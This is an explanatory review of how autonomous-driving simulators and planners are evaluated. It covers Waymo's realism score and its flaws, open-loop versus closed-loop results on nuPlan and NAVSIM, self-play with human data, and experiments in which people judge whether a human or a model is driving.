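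|---|---|---|---|
| Goes in 70% of runs, as people do | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Always goes | 1.00 | Almost 0 | 0.70 |

The less realistic simulator scores higher, by the same margin as in the earlier example about matching rates, because Waymo averages the likelihoods over scenarios. Averaging their logarithms would give a proper score, and the more realistic simulator would then score higher. The effect is weaker when a scenario contains several road users, because the formula in *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) takes the geometric mean over road users as well as time steps.

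### Which version, and what the leading models score

Realism scores from different years are not directly comparable. The 2023 paper gives collisions and road departures twice the weight of the other measurements. Its published totals fit weights of 0.18 for each of these two and 0.09 for each of the other seven, which add up to 0.99. The printed formula divides by the number of measurements, but the published totals leave out that step. The totals also include a correction to how Waymo detected collisions and road departures. Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* keeps the uncorrected results from before 5 December 2023, which Waymo used for the final ranking of the first challenge.

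In the later version that Cornelisse analyses, collisions and road departures count for 25% each, so these two yes-or-no measurements make up half the score. *TerraZero* (2026) gives the weights by group as 20% for motion, 45% for interaction and 35% for road position. Collisions take 25% of the score from the interaction group, which leaves 20% for distance to the nearest object and time to collision, the only other terms that describe how road users behave towards each other.

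The 2025 challenge ran from 31 March to 22 May, according to Waymo (2025). That year's rules added a tenth measurement, whether a vehicle runs a red light, and measured time to collision only for vehicles, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents*. Waymo has also smoothed its estimates of speed and acceleration, and it now checks for collisions using capsule shapes instead of rectangular boxes. Waymo's *Challenges* states that there is no formal challenge in 2026 but the leaderboards remain open, so the 2025 rules still apply.

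The table shows results with the 2025 weights. The RLFTSim scores come from Ahmadi and colleagues, and the others come from *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026).

| Simulated traffic | Motion | Interaction | Road position | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a constant velocity | 0.2253 | 0.4327 | 0.4535 | 0.3985 |
| TrajTok | 0.4887 | 0.8116 | 0.9207 | 0.7852 |
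| SMART-R1 | 0.4940 | 0.8109 | 0.9194 | 0.7855 |
| RLFTSim | 0.4927 | 0.8129 | 0.9210 | 0.7867 |
| Copy of the recording | 0.5565 | 0.8576 | 0.9593 | 0.8330 |

The three leading models are too close to rank. To compare entries from different years, Ahmadi and colleagues assume that every model has a perfect score for red lights. This assumption raises TrajTok's score by 0.0009, from 0.7852 to 0.7861, which is nearly as much as RLFTSim's 0.0012 lead over SMART-R1. On the validation data, the standard error of a single score was about 0.0003.

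Changes in the scoring rules shift scores by more than the differences between these models. BehaviorGPT, an earlier model, scored 0.747 under the 2024 rules and 0.764 after Ahmadi and colleagues converted its result to the 2025 weights.

Ahmadi and colleagues also trained RLFTSim with the realism score as the reward. This raised the starting model's score on the validation data from 0.7804 to 0.7830, while training on displacement error left it practically unchanged at 0.7801. A model trained this way may improve its score without becoming more realistic in respects that the score leaves out. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that scores may have levelled off partly because of flaws in the metric.

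### How the score responds to known changes

In a post, Cornelisse tested the score by changing recorded driving in known ways. The post probably dates from 2026, because it refers to the three years since the benchmark's release in 2023, although its suggested citation gives the year as 2025.

In the first tests, which used scenarios without recorded collisions or road departures, 32 copies of the recording scored 0.820. A random policy scored 0.454, even though its average displacement error was about 27 m, so a score of 0.72 does not mean that driving is 72% human-like. Cornelisse suggests dividing each score by that of the copied recording to make results on different sets of scenarios easier to compare. The random policy would still get 0.454/0.820, or 55%, so readers also need to know the score of a poor baseline.

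Cornelisse then added artificial collisions to the copied recordings and changed nothing else. One collision in each of the 32 runs reduced the score from 0.82 to 0.57. The loss of 0.25 equals the weight of the collision term, whose likelihood fell from 1 to almost 0. With the 2023 weights, the loss would have been 0.18.

Adding many collisions to a single run lowered the score by only about 0.008, because the other 31 runs still had no collision and the likelihood was therefore about 31/32, or 0.97. Cornelisse objects that a car that collides ten times is very different from one that collides once. Counting only the first collision can be defended for simulated traffic, because whatever follows a crash is unlikely to be a useful test. But the term also ignores severity, so a light bumper touch lowers the score as much as a head-on crash.

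The small penalty for a single bad run may matter more. One collision in 32 runs is a rate of about 3% per 8 s of driving, far above the human rate. A developer who looked only at the realism score could easily miss a drop of 0.008.

### Collisions and road departures that probably never happened

Cornelisse's next test used 5,000 uncleaned scenarios, chosen at random from Waymo's training data. Of the recorded trajectories, 4.2% contained a collision and 16.3% a road departure. These figures cover only the road users that Waymo selects for prediction. Their tracks tend to be less noisy, so the rates for all road users would probably be higher.

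Cornelisse thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, because the dataset shows ordinary driving. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) identifies stationary vehicles as one likely source, since they can have noisy positions or outlines that already overlap when the scenario begins. If the software places two parked cars slightly too close together, the benchmark registers a collision that lasts for the whole recording.

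The road departures probably have more varied causes. Lu and colleagues found a similar rate of about 17% in the recordings they used. According to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, incomplete maps can make a correctly recorded vehicle appear to cross the road boundary when it enters a car park. Pedestrians on a pavement are also outside the drivable area, so any in Cornelisse's sample would have counted as road departures even with no error in the data.

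Collisions and road departures in the recordings can lower the score of a model that avoids them. Cornelisse compared an exact copy of the recordings with an imaginary driver who follows the same paths but never collides or leaves the road. Cornelisse created this driver by setting all the collision and road-departure indicators to zero and leaving the other measurements unchanged. The imaginary driver scored 0.72, far below the exact copy.

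Cornelisse notes that a score of 0.72 would rank 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. That ranking is only a rough guide, because the leaderboard uses different scenarios and the same score would have ranked around the middle or lower on the 2024 leaderboard. The comparison with the exact copy is more reliable because both were scored on the same scenarios.

A few false events can have a large effect because of the geometric mean. Suppose a scenario has five road users to score, and a map error makes one of them appear to leave the road in the recording. If nobody leaves the road in any simulated run, the likelihood for road departures falls from almost 1 to about 0.31 under Ahmadi and colleagues' formula. With a weight of 0.25, that one error lowers the model's score for the scenario by about 0.17.

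While testing ways to train a traffic model, Wang and colleagues found a real example in one scenario, where noise in the recording made a human-driven car appear to touch the road boundary. They started with a model that imitates recordings, then trained it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes such as avoiding collisions.

| Result in this scenario | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning |
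|---|---|---|
| Off-road rate | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Likelihood for road departures | 0.771 | 0.176 |
| Realism score | 0.700 | 0.550 |

The safer model lost 0.15, almost all of it from the road-departure term, which contributed (0.771 − 0.176) × 0.25 = 0.149. From a manual review, Wang and colleagues estimate that noise distorts the comparison in about 6% of the validation scenarios. Cornelisse's figure of 16.3% is not directly comparable because it includes every recorded trajectory that the software marked as off-road, whatever the reason.

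Safer driving did not always lower the overall score. Wang and colleagues tried several methods and measured the average results on a sample of validation scenarios:

| Method | Collision rate | Off-road rate | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.124 | 0.153 | 0.724 |
| Reinforcement learning (A2C) | 0.075 | 0.107 | 0.703 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.093 | 0.120 | 0.728 |
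| Imitation, keeping the safest of many runs | 0.115 | 0.052 | 0.758 |

A2C had the fewest collisions but the lowest score. Label noise may explain part of this, but Wang and colleagues also found that its simulated vehicles had become too cautious and too similar to each other, which made them less realistic. GRPO limits how far the model can move from the original imitation model, and it improved both safety and the score slightly. Keeping the safest runs cut the off-road rate by two thirds and raised the score the most. So although false road departures penalise safe driving in some scenarios, a model can still gain on average by staying on the road.

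### What the benchmark was built for

The main reply to Cornelisse's criticism is that Waymo built the benchmark to score how closely simulated traffic matches the distribution of real driving, not to approve a planner. Montali and colleagues argue that some real drivers are distracted, and that a poor planner should sometimes collide with simulated traffic. They add that a model designed to minimise collisions may remove the rare behaviour that a simulation needs. Cornelisse acknowledges this purpose in a footnote but argues that sim agents also have to be controllable and easy to interpret, so that developers can tell why a test failed.

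This reply is a reason not to give a flawless driver the highest score automatically, but it does not justify rewarding a model for reproducing labelling errors. For example, a simulated car that drives off the road because the map omitted a car park entrance is not behaving like a distracted driver.

The benchmark is also poorly suited to testing whether simulated drivers crash as often as people do. Montali and colleagues note that the dataset contains few examples of rare, dangerous driving. When a recording has no collision, the collision term lowers the score for every simulated collision, which encourages developers to remove the mistakes that Montali and colleagues want to keep. Noisy recordings can contain false collisions, and the term also penalises models that avoid them. The overall score can still favour a model that crashes more. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play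 and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, had a worse collision rate than the alternatives.

The benchmark also does not measure how simulated traffic reacts to an unfamiliar planner, which is a more serious limitation for testing planners. Entrants simulate Waymo's vehicle along with all other road users, and they upload finished paths instead of software. The rules require a separate model for Waymo's vehicle so that developers could replace that model later, but Waymo scores only the pair of models the entrant chose. A traffic model could score well because its vehicles rarely get in each other's way, then respond badly when a new planner pushes into a gap.

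The rules also require models to update their decisions ten times a second, but in 2023 Waymo could check this only by reading the entrants' reports. Wayformer's repeated run scored 0.575 when the model replanned twice a second and 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second. Its developers had trained it in open loop, and frequent replanning apparently let its errors build up more. An entrant could therefore score higher by making the simulated drivers less responsive, even though a planner test needs responsive drivers. Montali and colleagues suggest testing the traffic with separate planners that entrants do not control.

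Cornelisse proposes treating collisions and road departures as limits that a model must meet, separately from its similarity to people. He also proposes adding measurements of timing, gap acceptance and yielding. Researchers could calculate some of these measurements from the runs that entrants already submit. For merges with similar lead times and speeds, they could compare how often the ramp vehicle goes first in the simulated runs and in the recordings. This would require many recorded merges, because each recording contains only one outcome, but it would test a decision that the current score measures only indirectly.

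## Whether resemblance to recordings predicts how a system drives

Resemblance scores take little computation, and developers would like to use them to predict how a system will drive once its own actions take effect. Researchers have tested this by ranking the same planners in open-loop and closed-loop evaluation and comparing the rankings. Across planners of different designs, displacement error has predicted closed-loop driving poorly, and on nuPlan the planners with lower error tended to drive worse. Scores based mainly on collisions and progress have predicted it better, but they measure something other than resemblance.

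### How small errors build up

If a planner steers a car 1° to the left of the lane direction on a straight road at 20 m/s, the car is 0.35 m off course after one second. In open loop, that error never grows, but in closed loop the car keeps drifting unless the planner corrects it. A car 1.8 m wide that starts in the middle of a 3.7 m lane would reach the line after about 2.7 s.

A planner that learned only from recordings may be bad at steering back from the edge of its lane, because human drivers rarely drift that far and the recordings contain few examples of the correction. After one mistake, the planner faces a situation unlike those it learned from, a problem called distribution shift, which makes another mistake more likely. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early remedy in ChauffeurNet, a planner from 2018 whose developers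 added artificially disturbed paths to the training data.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a model of all the road users in a scene to reproduce recorded actions, but its simulated vehicles slowly drifted from the recorded paths. The researchers then fine-tuned the model by letting it drive in closed loop and penalising collisions and distance from the recorded positions. For the larger of their two models, this reduced the average displacement error in simulation from 4.5 to 2.4 m, using the same recordings.

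Timing errors can also build up. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a planner that drives slightly too slowly. It might lose about 2% of its progress score over 4 s, but over a whole route it might miss a green light, wait through the red phase and eventually run out of time. They suggest this as a possible reason that open-loop and closed-loop results differ, but did not test it directly.

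### Scoring well by continuing past motion

A program that continues its present motion can have a low displacement error, just as one that repeats the last label can have a high matching rate. Suppose the human driver holds a steady speed in 90% of test cases and brakes at 2 m/s² in the other 10%. A program that always keeps its present speed makes no error in the steady cases. In the braking cases, it is 1, 4 and 9 m too far ahead after one, two and three seconds, so its average error over all cases is about 0.47 m. A planner that brakes whenever the human does but is always 0.5 m off scores worse, even though only the first program would run into a queue of traffic.

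This problem arose in practice with nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied planners that receive camera images and "ego status", meaning the vehicle's own speed and similar quantities. The driving in nuScenes is fairly simple, and these planners relied mainly on ego status and made little use of the images. According to Wang and colleagues, a small network given only speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop results of the time.

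*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) accepts this finding but defends open-loop tests. It attributes the problem to the choice of test data and metrics, and notes that open-loop tests are fast enough to guide development. Its comparisons separate planners that use ego status from those that do not, which at least keeps the first group from having an unfair advantage.

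Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, measured how using a vehicle's past motion as input affects closed-loop driving. They trained a small network, PDM-Open, that has no information about other road users. With only the vehicle's current motion as input, it scored 69 out of 100 in nuPlan's open-loop test. Adding the vehicle's motion over the previous two seconds raised the open-loop score to 72 but lowered the closed-loop score with reactive traffic from 51 to 38.

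A likely explanation is that past motion in a recording already contains the human driver's reaction. If the driver has begun to brake for a queue, a program can predict more braking without detecting the queue. In closed loop, the past motion is the program's own, so it doesn't contain a human's reaction.

### Opposite rankings on nuPlan

Dauner and colleagues evaluated several planners on nuPlan's open-loop test and both of its closed-loop tests, using 1,118 scenarios. The open-loop score here covers the next 8 s of each proposed path.

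| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, log replay | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, with lane centreline and past motion | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The first four planners learned from recordings, while PDM-Closed and the Intelligent Driver Model follow hand-written rules. Dauner and colleagues describe the two kinds of score as negatively correlated. For the first six planners with reactive traffic, Spearman's rank correlation is about −0.77, on a scale from 1 (the two rankings agree completely) to −1 (one ranking is the reverse of the other). With so few planners, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in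 ten.

PDM-Hybrid is more convincing evidence because it changes the open-loop score without changing the driving. It uses PDM-Closed's path for the first 2 s and adds learned corrections to the rest, so that the path ends closer to where a human driver would be. The corrections doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84. nuPlan's controller uses only the first 2 s of each plan before the planner replaces it, so both closed-loop scores stayed the same. When the researchers applied the corrections to the whole path, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the closed-loop score with reactive traffic fell to 58.

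In one example, the rule-based planner scored poorly in open loop because it chose a different lane from the human driver, but it scored well in closed loop because it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human driver's lane but drifted off the road as its errors built up.

Part of PDM-Closed's lead in the closed-loop scores may come from being designed for the test, because it simulates 15 possible paths and chooses between them with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's scoring rules. It also never changes lanes. The results still show that an 8 s displacement score is a poor way to choose a planner. Dauner and colleagues suggest assessing human-like behaviour by comparing only about the first 2 s of the plan, the part that affects the driving.

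### Scores that predict closed-loop driving better

*NAVSIM* (2024) keeps the speed of an open-loop test but scores the consequences of a plan instead of its distance from the human path. The planner makes one plan, and a simulator moves the vehicle along it for 4 s under log replay. The score is:

no at-fault collision × staying on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

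Each term lies between 0 and 1. A plan that passes every check but makes only 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or 0.92. A plan that causes a serious collision scores 0. The planner that yielded in the earlier merge example had an average displacement error of 7.0 m, but on this metric it would lose only some of its progress score.

*NAVSIM* reports that this score tracked closed-loop results on nuPlan consistently better than the displacement score did. The agreement was closer when the planners replanned only twice a second. This fits the account of how errors build up, because a vehicle that follows each plan for longer behaves more as it does in the open-loop test.

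A single 4 s plan cannot show whether a planner recovers from its mistakes. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds a second 4 s stage. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that the planner must then plan again from artificial sensor views that depend on what it did in the first stage. The two-stage scores correlated strongly with 8 s closed-loop scores from nuPlan, particularly among learned planners. According to Wang and colleagues, this version of NAVSIM also removes the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver broke it in the same scene. This exemption reduces the effect of map errors, but it can also hide a real fault that the planner shares with the driver.

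Wang and colleagues tested whether such scores predict results in a different simulator. They collected published results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other vehicles react to the tested one. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

For seven planners with a published displacement error, the reported correlation between that error and the driving score is −0.36 (p = 0.43), but the seven listed pairs of values give only about −0.14. If lower errors went with better driving, the correlation would be negative, but with seven planners, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The 95% interval around −0.14 runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, so a strong relationship remains possible.

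The NAVSIM score was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.90 (p = 0.002) across eight planners. Part of this correlation comes from the three weakest planners, which rank in the same order on both benchmarks. Among the other five, the correlation is 0.6. Most of the published scores come from single runs, and repeated runs of the same planner can differ by about 5 points.

Progress was the part of the NAVSIM score that best predicted the driving score (0.83), while avoiding at-fault collisions was the worst predictor of the four parts tested (0.45). All eight planners scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on collisions, too close together to distinguish them well. SafeDrive had the best results for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. However, they also say that the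 version of Bench2Drive behind these scores reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so that explanation is doubtful.

### Larger models of the same design

Open-loop results may be more informative when the planners differ only in size or training data. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report from Waymo, describes a series of models with up to 118 million parameters. The models predicted recorded motion better as the researchers used more computing power to train them. After a short additional training stage, the same models drove a simulated vehicle for 30 s at a time, and the number of failed scenarios also fell steadily with more computing power. The report concludes that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

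This is a fairer comparison than one between unrelated planners, but the closed-loop measure, like the open-loop one, partly measures resemblance to the human driver. A scenario counted as a failure if the vehicle collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The result therefore partly shows that models which resemble people in open loop also resemble them in closed loop. The report does not separate the three kinds of failure, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions.

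*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that errors in predicted paths fell predictably as training data increased, with a correlation of −0.963 on logarithmic scales, but closed-loop driving did not keep improving in the same way. Waymo increased model size and training data together, which may partly explain why its results were more favourable.

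### A driver model that crashed where people changed lanes

The same problem affects the driver models that planners use to predict what other drivers will do. In 2021, Siebinga and colleagues tested a published model that chooses actions by maximising a reward. The reward has four parts: keeping a preferred speed, staying in the lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other vehicles. Inverse reinforcement learning, described earlier, finds the weight of each part from a recording.

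One study fitted separate weights to each of 5,581 lane changes to the left from the highD recordings. The fitting failed for 2,302 of them, which left 3,279. Each fitted model then drove from the start of the lane change it had learned from. The conditions were as favourable as possible, since the model had been fitted to the human solution and was given the exact future movements of the vehicles around it.

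The first stage of their test checks which manoeuvre the model chooses. It looks for a collision, then for leaving the road, then for a lane change, and classes everything else as following the vehicle ahead.

| Outcome | Human drivers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 100% | 40.2% |
| Collision | 0% | 26.7% |
| Following the vehicle ahead | 0% | 18.1% |
| Leaving the road | 0% | 15.0% |

The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases. Displacement error could have been small in many of these failures, because a car that clips another may be less than a metre from the human path. If failed fits also count as failures, the model reproduced only 24% of the original lane changes.

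The second stage checks how the model carries out an acceptable manoeuvre, using measures that human-factors research has found relevant to that manoeuvre. For lane changes, Siebinga and colleagues used the time gap to the vehicle ahead and the inverse of the time to collision, both measured as the car crossed the line. The time gap averaged 0.85 s for the model and 1.05 s for people. The inverse time to collision averaged 0.47 per second for the model and 0.19 for people, which correspond to times to collision of about 2.1 and 5.3 s. These differences are statistically clear but modest compared with the variation between lane changes (0.23 and 0.30 standard deviations). When the model stayed in its lane, it tended to tailgate, whereas human drivers' gaps varied around a preferred distance.

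Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the reward term for keeping away from other vehicles. This term penalises being within a fixed area around another vehicle, but people often enter that area when they change lanes. The fitting procedure can match this behaviour only by giving the term a low weight. With so small a penalty for getting close, the model does not change lanes and runs into the vehicle ahead. Learning from safe human driving therefore made the model more dangerous. The model also planned only 0.2 s ahead, so a longer horizon might have helped.

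The result applies to one model and does not show what a planner would do with such predictions. A false prediction of a crash might make a planner brake unnecessarily, while a false prediction that another driver will stay in lane might make it pull out. The two stages separate these errors, which a single average would combine.

### Self-play with a small amount of human data

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt et al.) compares imitation with self-play, in which copies of the same driving program learn by driving among each other. The program gains a point for reaching its destination and loses one for colliding or leaving the road. The reward does not require it to drive as people do, so it may learn habits that work only among copies of itself.

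To prevent this, the researchers added what they call an anchor. They first trained a separate model to imitate a small set of human drivers, then froze it. During self-play, they penalised the program for differing from the anchor in the probability it gave to each action. If τ(a) is the anchor's probability for action a and π(a) is the program's, the difference is:

D = sum over all actions of τ(a) × ln[τ(a) / π(a)]

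Suppose the anchor gives braking a probability of 70% and accelerating 30%. A program that gives them 60% and 40% differs from the anchor by 0.02, and one that gives them 10% and 90% differs by 1.03. The researchers multiply this difference by 0.075 to get the penalty, so a program can still depart from the anchor when this helps it avoid a crash. They calculate the penalty in the situations the program reaches during self-play, including ones that no human driver in the data encountered.

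The anchor can be useful even if it drives poorly. Trained on 30 minutes of data, it chose an action close to the recorded one about 87% of the time in open loop, but it reached its destination safely in only 37% of scenarios in closed loop. With 30 hours of data, these figures were 95% and 67%. The program trained with the 30-minute anchor succeeded in 97% of scenarios.

The researchers tested each program on 10,000 recordings from Waymo's dataset. The program drove one vehicle while the others moved as recorded. They compared the results with those of SMART, an imitation model with some additional closed-loop training.

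| Training | Human data | Realism score | At-fault collisions | All collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | About 0.725 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Self-play alone | None | 0.680 | 2.1% | 2.7% |

Adding 30 minutes of human data to self-play raised the realism score and cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. Collisions also became less severe. The share with a change in speed above 15 mph (24 km/h) fell from 23.3% to 2.0%, although the program trained with human data had too few collisions for a precise estimate. The average displacement error fell from 14.1 to 5.9 m, mainly because the program took longer to complete each scenario (6.4 s on average, up from 3.8 s).

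SMART, however, had the highest realism score and more than twice the at-fault collision rate of the anchored programs. Resemblance and safety both improved when the researchers added human data to self-play, but ranking the two training methods by realism score alone would have put the model that caused more collisions first.

The disadvantage of SMART, which learns by imitation, largely disappeared in difficult interactions. In the 200 scenarios where the tested vehicle's recorded path crossed the most other paths, SMART's at-fault collision rate was 2.7%, compared with 2.6% for the self-play program trained with 30 minutes of human data and 2.8% for the one trained with 3 hours. Self-play alone had a rate of 4.9%, so adding human data still reduced collisions in these scenarios.

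### What log replay can show

These collision rates come from log replay, where the other road users cannot react. The test is most reliable when the tested vehicle hits something that could not have avoided it, such as a parked car or a vehicle braking ahead. It is also informative while the tested vehicle stays close to its recorded position, because other road users would then have little reason to behave differently than they did in the recording.

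Once the tested vehicle makes a different decision, a replayed vehicle may run into it from behind, as in the earlier merge example. To exclude such cases, Cornelisse and colleagues count a collision as the tested vehicle's fault only if the other vehicle is in front and the tested vehicle is moving towards it. But the rule can also exclude collisions caused by the tested vehicle's bad driving, such as when it cuts in 5 m ahead of a faster car and that car hits it from behind. The table above therefore also includes all collisions, and SMART is the worst of the four on that measure.

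Log replay also favours a planner that repeats the recorded decision. Suppose the recorded ramp driver went first and the main-road driver braked to make room. A tested vehicle that goes at the same moment will have a gap, because the replayed driver brakes at the recorded time. If it goes two seconds later, the gap may have closed, although a real driver might have kept it open. A low collision rate in log replay is therefore partly another measure of resemblance. The recorded human path's score also depended on how the other vehicles behaved. In Dauner and colleagues' table, it scored 94 with log replay but only 80 when the other vehicles followed a rule instead of responding as the original drivers had.

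This bias should have helped SMART, the model with the highest realism score, so it probably does not explain SMART's higher collision rate. It may, however, exaggerate how much human data helps self-play, because the anchored program keeps closer to the recorded timing. The benefit was smaller when vehicles following the Intelligent Driver Model took the place of the replayed ones in the 200 interactive scenarios. The at-fault collision rate was 3.8% for self-play alone, 2.8% with 30 minutes of human data and 3.6% with 3 hours. Those vehicles react only to what is ahead of them in their lane, so this is still a limited test of how people would respond.

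A program can also learn to take advantage of traffic that never reacts. The researchers trained some programs among replayed vehicles instead of in self-play. These had at-fault collision rates of 0.2% to 0.3% in log replay, the lowest in the study, but 0.8% to 1.2% when copies of the same program controlled all the vehicles. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that combines simulated camera images with replayed traffic, lists the traffic's lack of reactions as its main limitation.

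Developers often only need to know which of several planners is better, and log replay may be more reliable for that than for estimating a collision rate. Peng and colleagues ranked 64 versions of a simple planner in log replay and in traffic controlled by four learned models. They treated the log-replay ranking as correct because they had no results from real roads. The rankings from the learned models correlated at 0.845 to 0.866 with the log-replay ranking and at 0.911 to 0.959 with one another. They may be more like one another because the learned models react to the planner and log replay does not, or because the models share the same design and training data and make the same mistakes. Only tests of the same planners among human drivers could show which ranking is right.

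## Experiments in which people judge the driving

Other road users have to understand and accept an automated vehicle, so some researchers ask people to judge its driving. They use four main designs:

- People watch or meet a vehicle and guess whether a human is driving. This is a driving Turing test, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a judge could tell a machine from a person in conversation.
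- People rate how human-like or realistic the driving is, usually on a scale of five or seven points.
- People grade several trajectories that a vehicle could follow from the same starting situation.
- People drive against the system in a simulator, and researchers record how they respond as well as what they say.

What people can judge also depends on how they experience the driving. Someone watching a video can't feel jerk, and only a driver in the encounter can find out how the other vehicle reacts to being blocked.

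### Guessing from video clips

In *Turing in the Driver's Seat*, Stanton, Eriksson and colleagues asked 769 people to judge whether a human or Tesla's Autopilot software was driving in 60 five-second clips of a Tesla changing lanes on British motorways and dual carriageways. Each made half of the lane changes. Of the 34,325 answers, 50.3% were correct, about what guessing would produce. Viewers answered "Autopilot" 50.2% of the time when Autopilot was driving and 49.5% of the time when the human was.

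The sample is large, but the clips contain little decision-making. The person in the Tesla chose when to start each automated lane change by moving the indicator stalk, and Autopilot only carried out the manoeuvre. The clips were filmed from behind the Tesla, and all the lane changes succeeded. The result therefore concerns how a routine lane change looks from behind, and provides little evidence about how Autopilot settles a conflict with another driver.

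Woo and Ahn (2024), in *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models*, tested an interaction. They connected two driving simulators, put a person in one vehicle and had another vehicle cut in ahead of it. Either a human or one of three models drove the second vehicle:

- The optimised model minimises a cost that covers safety, comfort and progress, using a prediction of the other driver's acceleration learned from the NGSIM recordings.
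- The game-theory model weighs the safety of a cut-in against the space it gains.
- The rule-based model holds a constant speed and cuts in only if the time to collision is long enough.

Each of the four drivers cut in from four starting positions, which gave 16 clips. Ninety-two people watched the clips online and said whether the driver in each was human. The last column of the table gives what their accuracy would be with equal numbers of human and model clips, calculated by averaging the share of human clips and the share of model clips that they identified correctly.

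| Driver of the vehicle cutting in | Answered "human" | Accuracy against the human clips |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 69% | |
| Optimised model | 74% | 47.5% |
| Game-theory model | 63% | 53% |
| Rule-based model | 35% | 67% |

The optimised model's 74% measures how well its clips fit the viewers' idea of human driving. That idea is imperfect, since viewers took the real human for a machine 31% of the time, so the higher percentage does not make the model more human than the human driver. The target for a model is therefore 69%, and a higher figure departs from it just as a lower one does. If viewers had answered "human" for every clip of the optimised model, they would clearly have been responding to some difference between it and the human driver, even though they drew the wrong conclusion. Woo and Ahn also warn that a higher percentage does not necessarily mean greater human-likeness, and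 compare each model with the human figure instead.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show equivalence

Woo and Ahn found a significant difference among the four drivers overall (p < 0.001, Friedman test). In pairwise comparisons, neither the optimised model nor the game-theory model differed significantly from the human driver. Woo and Ahn concluded that viewers could not tell these two models from a human.

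That conclusion is too strong. A significance test measures how surprising the observed difference would be if the true difference were zero. A result that isn't significant can mean either that there is no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Each percentage comes from at most 92 × 4 = 368 answers. If those answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the human driver and the game-theory model would run from about −1 to 13 percentage points. For the optimised model, which viewers took for human more often, the interval would run from about 2 points below the human figure to 11 points above it.

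To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference they would accept, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit. Both models would pass with a limit of 15 points and fail with a limit of 5. An experiment would need about 970 answers per driver to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 69% and 63%. Even with more viewers, four clips per driver would still be a small sample of how each driver cuts in.

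The two models are almost equally far from the human figure, at 5 and 6 points. Woo and Ahn call the optimised model the most similar to humans because of its p-value, but a p-value depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the difference, so it does not measure similarity.

### Passengers on real roads

*Do autonomous vehicles drive like humans?* (2022) describes an Italian experiment with 546 passengers in cars with Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. The passengers could not see the driver. Interviewers on board asked them whether the human or the software had just braked, accelerated or kept the car in its lane.

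In most conditions, the share of correct answers did not differ significantly from 50%. But passengers recognised the software in 62% to 69% of cases when it braked moderately, or when it kept the lane above 100 km/h and in heavy traffic. An average over all conditions would have hidden these differences. As with the Tesla clips, the questions were about how the car carried out a basic task, so the experiment does not show whether passengers would recognise the software's decisions to yield or go.

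The paper suggests that automated cars could be allowed on the road if their safety is guaranteed and people cannot distinguish them from human-driven cars in everyday conditions. The safety condition is essential because a passenger's guess about who is driving on an ordinary stretch of road provides almost no information about collisions.

### Driving against the system

Woo and Ahn also had participants drive the vehicle that another vehicle cut in front of. These participants answered "human" for 75% of the human driver's cut-ins, 62.5% for both the optimised and the game-theory models, and 12.5% for the rule-based one. These percentages could come from as few as eight answers each for the human and the three models. Five out of eight is compatible with a true rate between about 25% and 91%, so the results don't show whether the two better models differ from the human or from each other.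 Woo and Ahn describe the sample as small and planned to test more than 30 people.

They also asked the drivers for their reasons, and three cues stood out:

- A cut-in seemed more human when the sideways speed rose and then fell.
- A sudden, large steering movement at the start seemed less human than natural variation in steering.
- Slowing down while crossing the lane marking seemed less human.

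All three cues concern the motion rather than the decision to cut in. Woo and Ahn changed the optimised model's cost function to produce smoother steering and later braking, but had not yet reported whether people found the new version more human.

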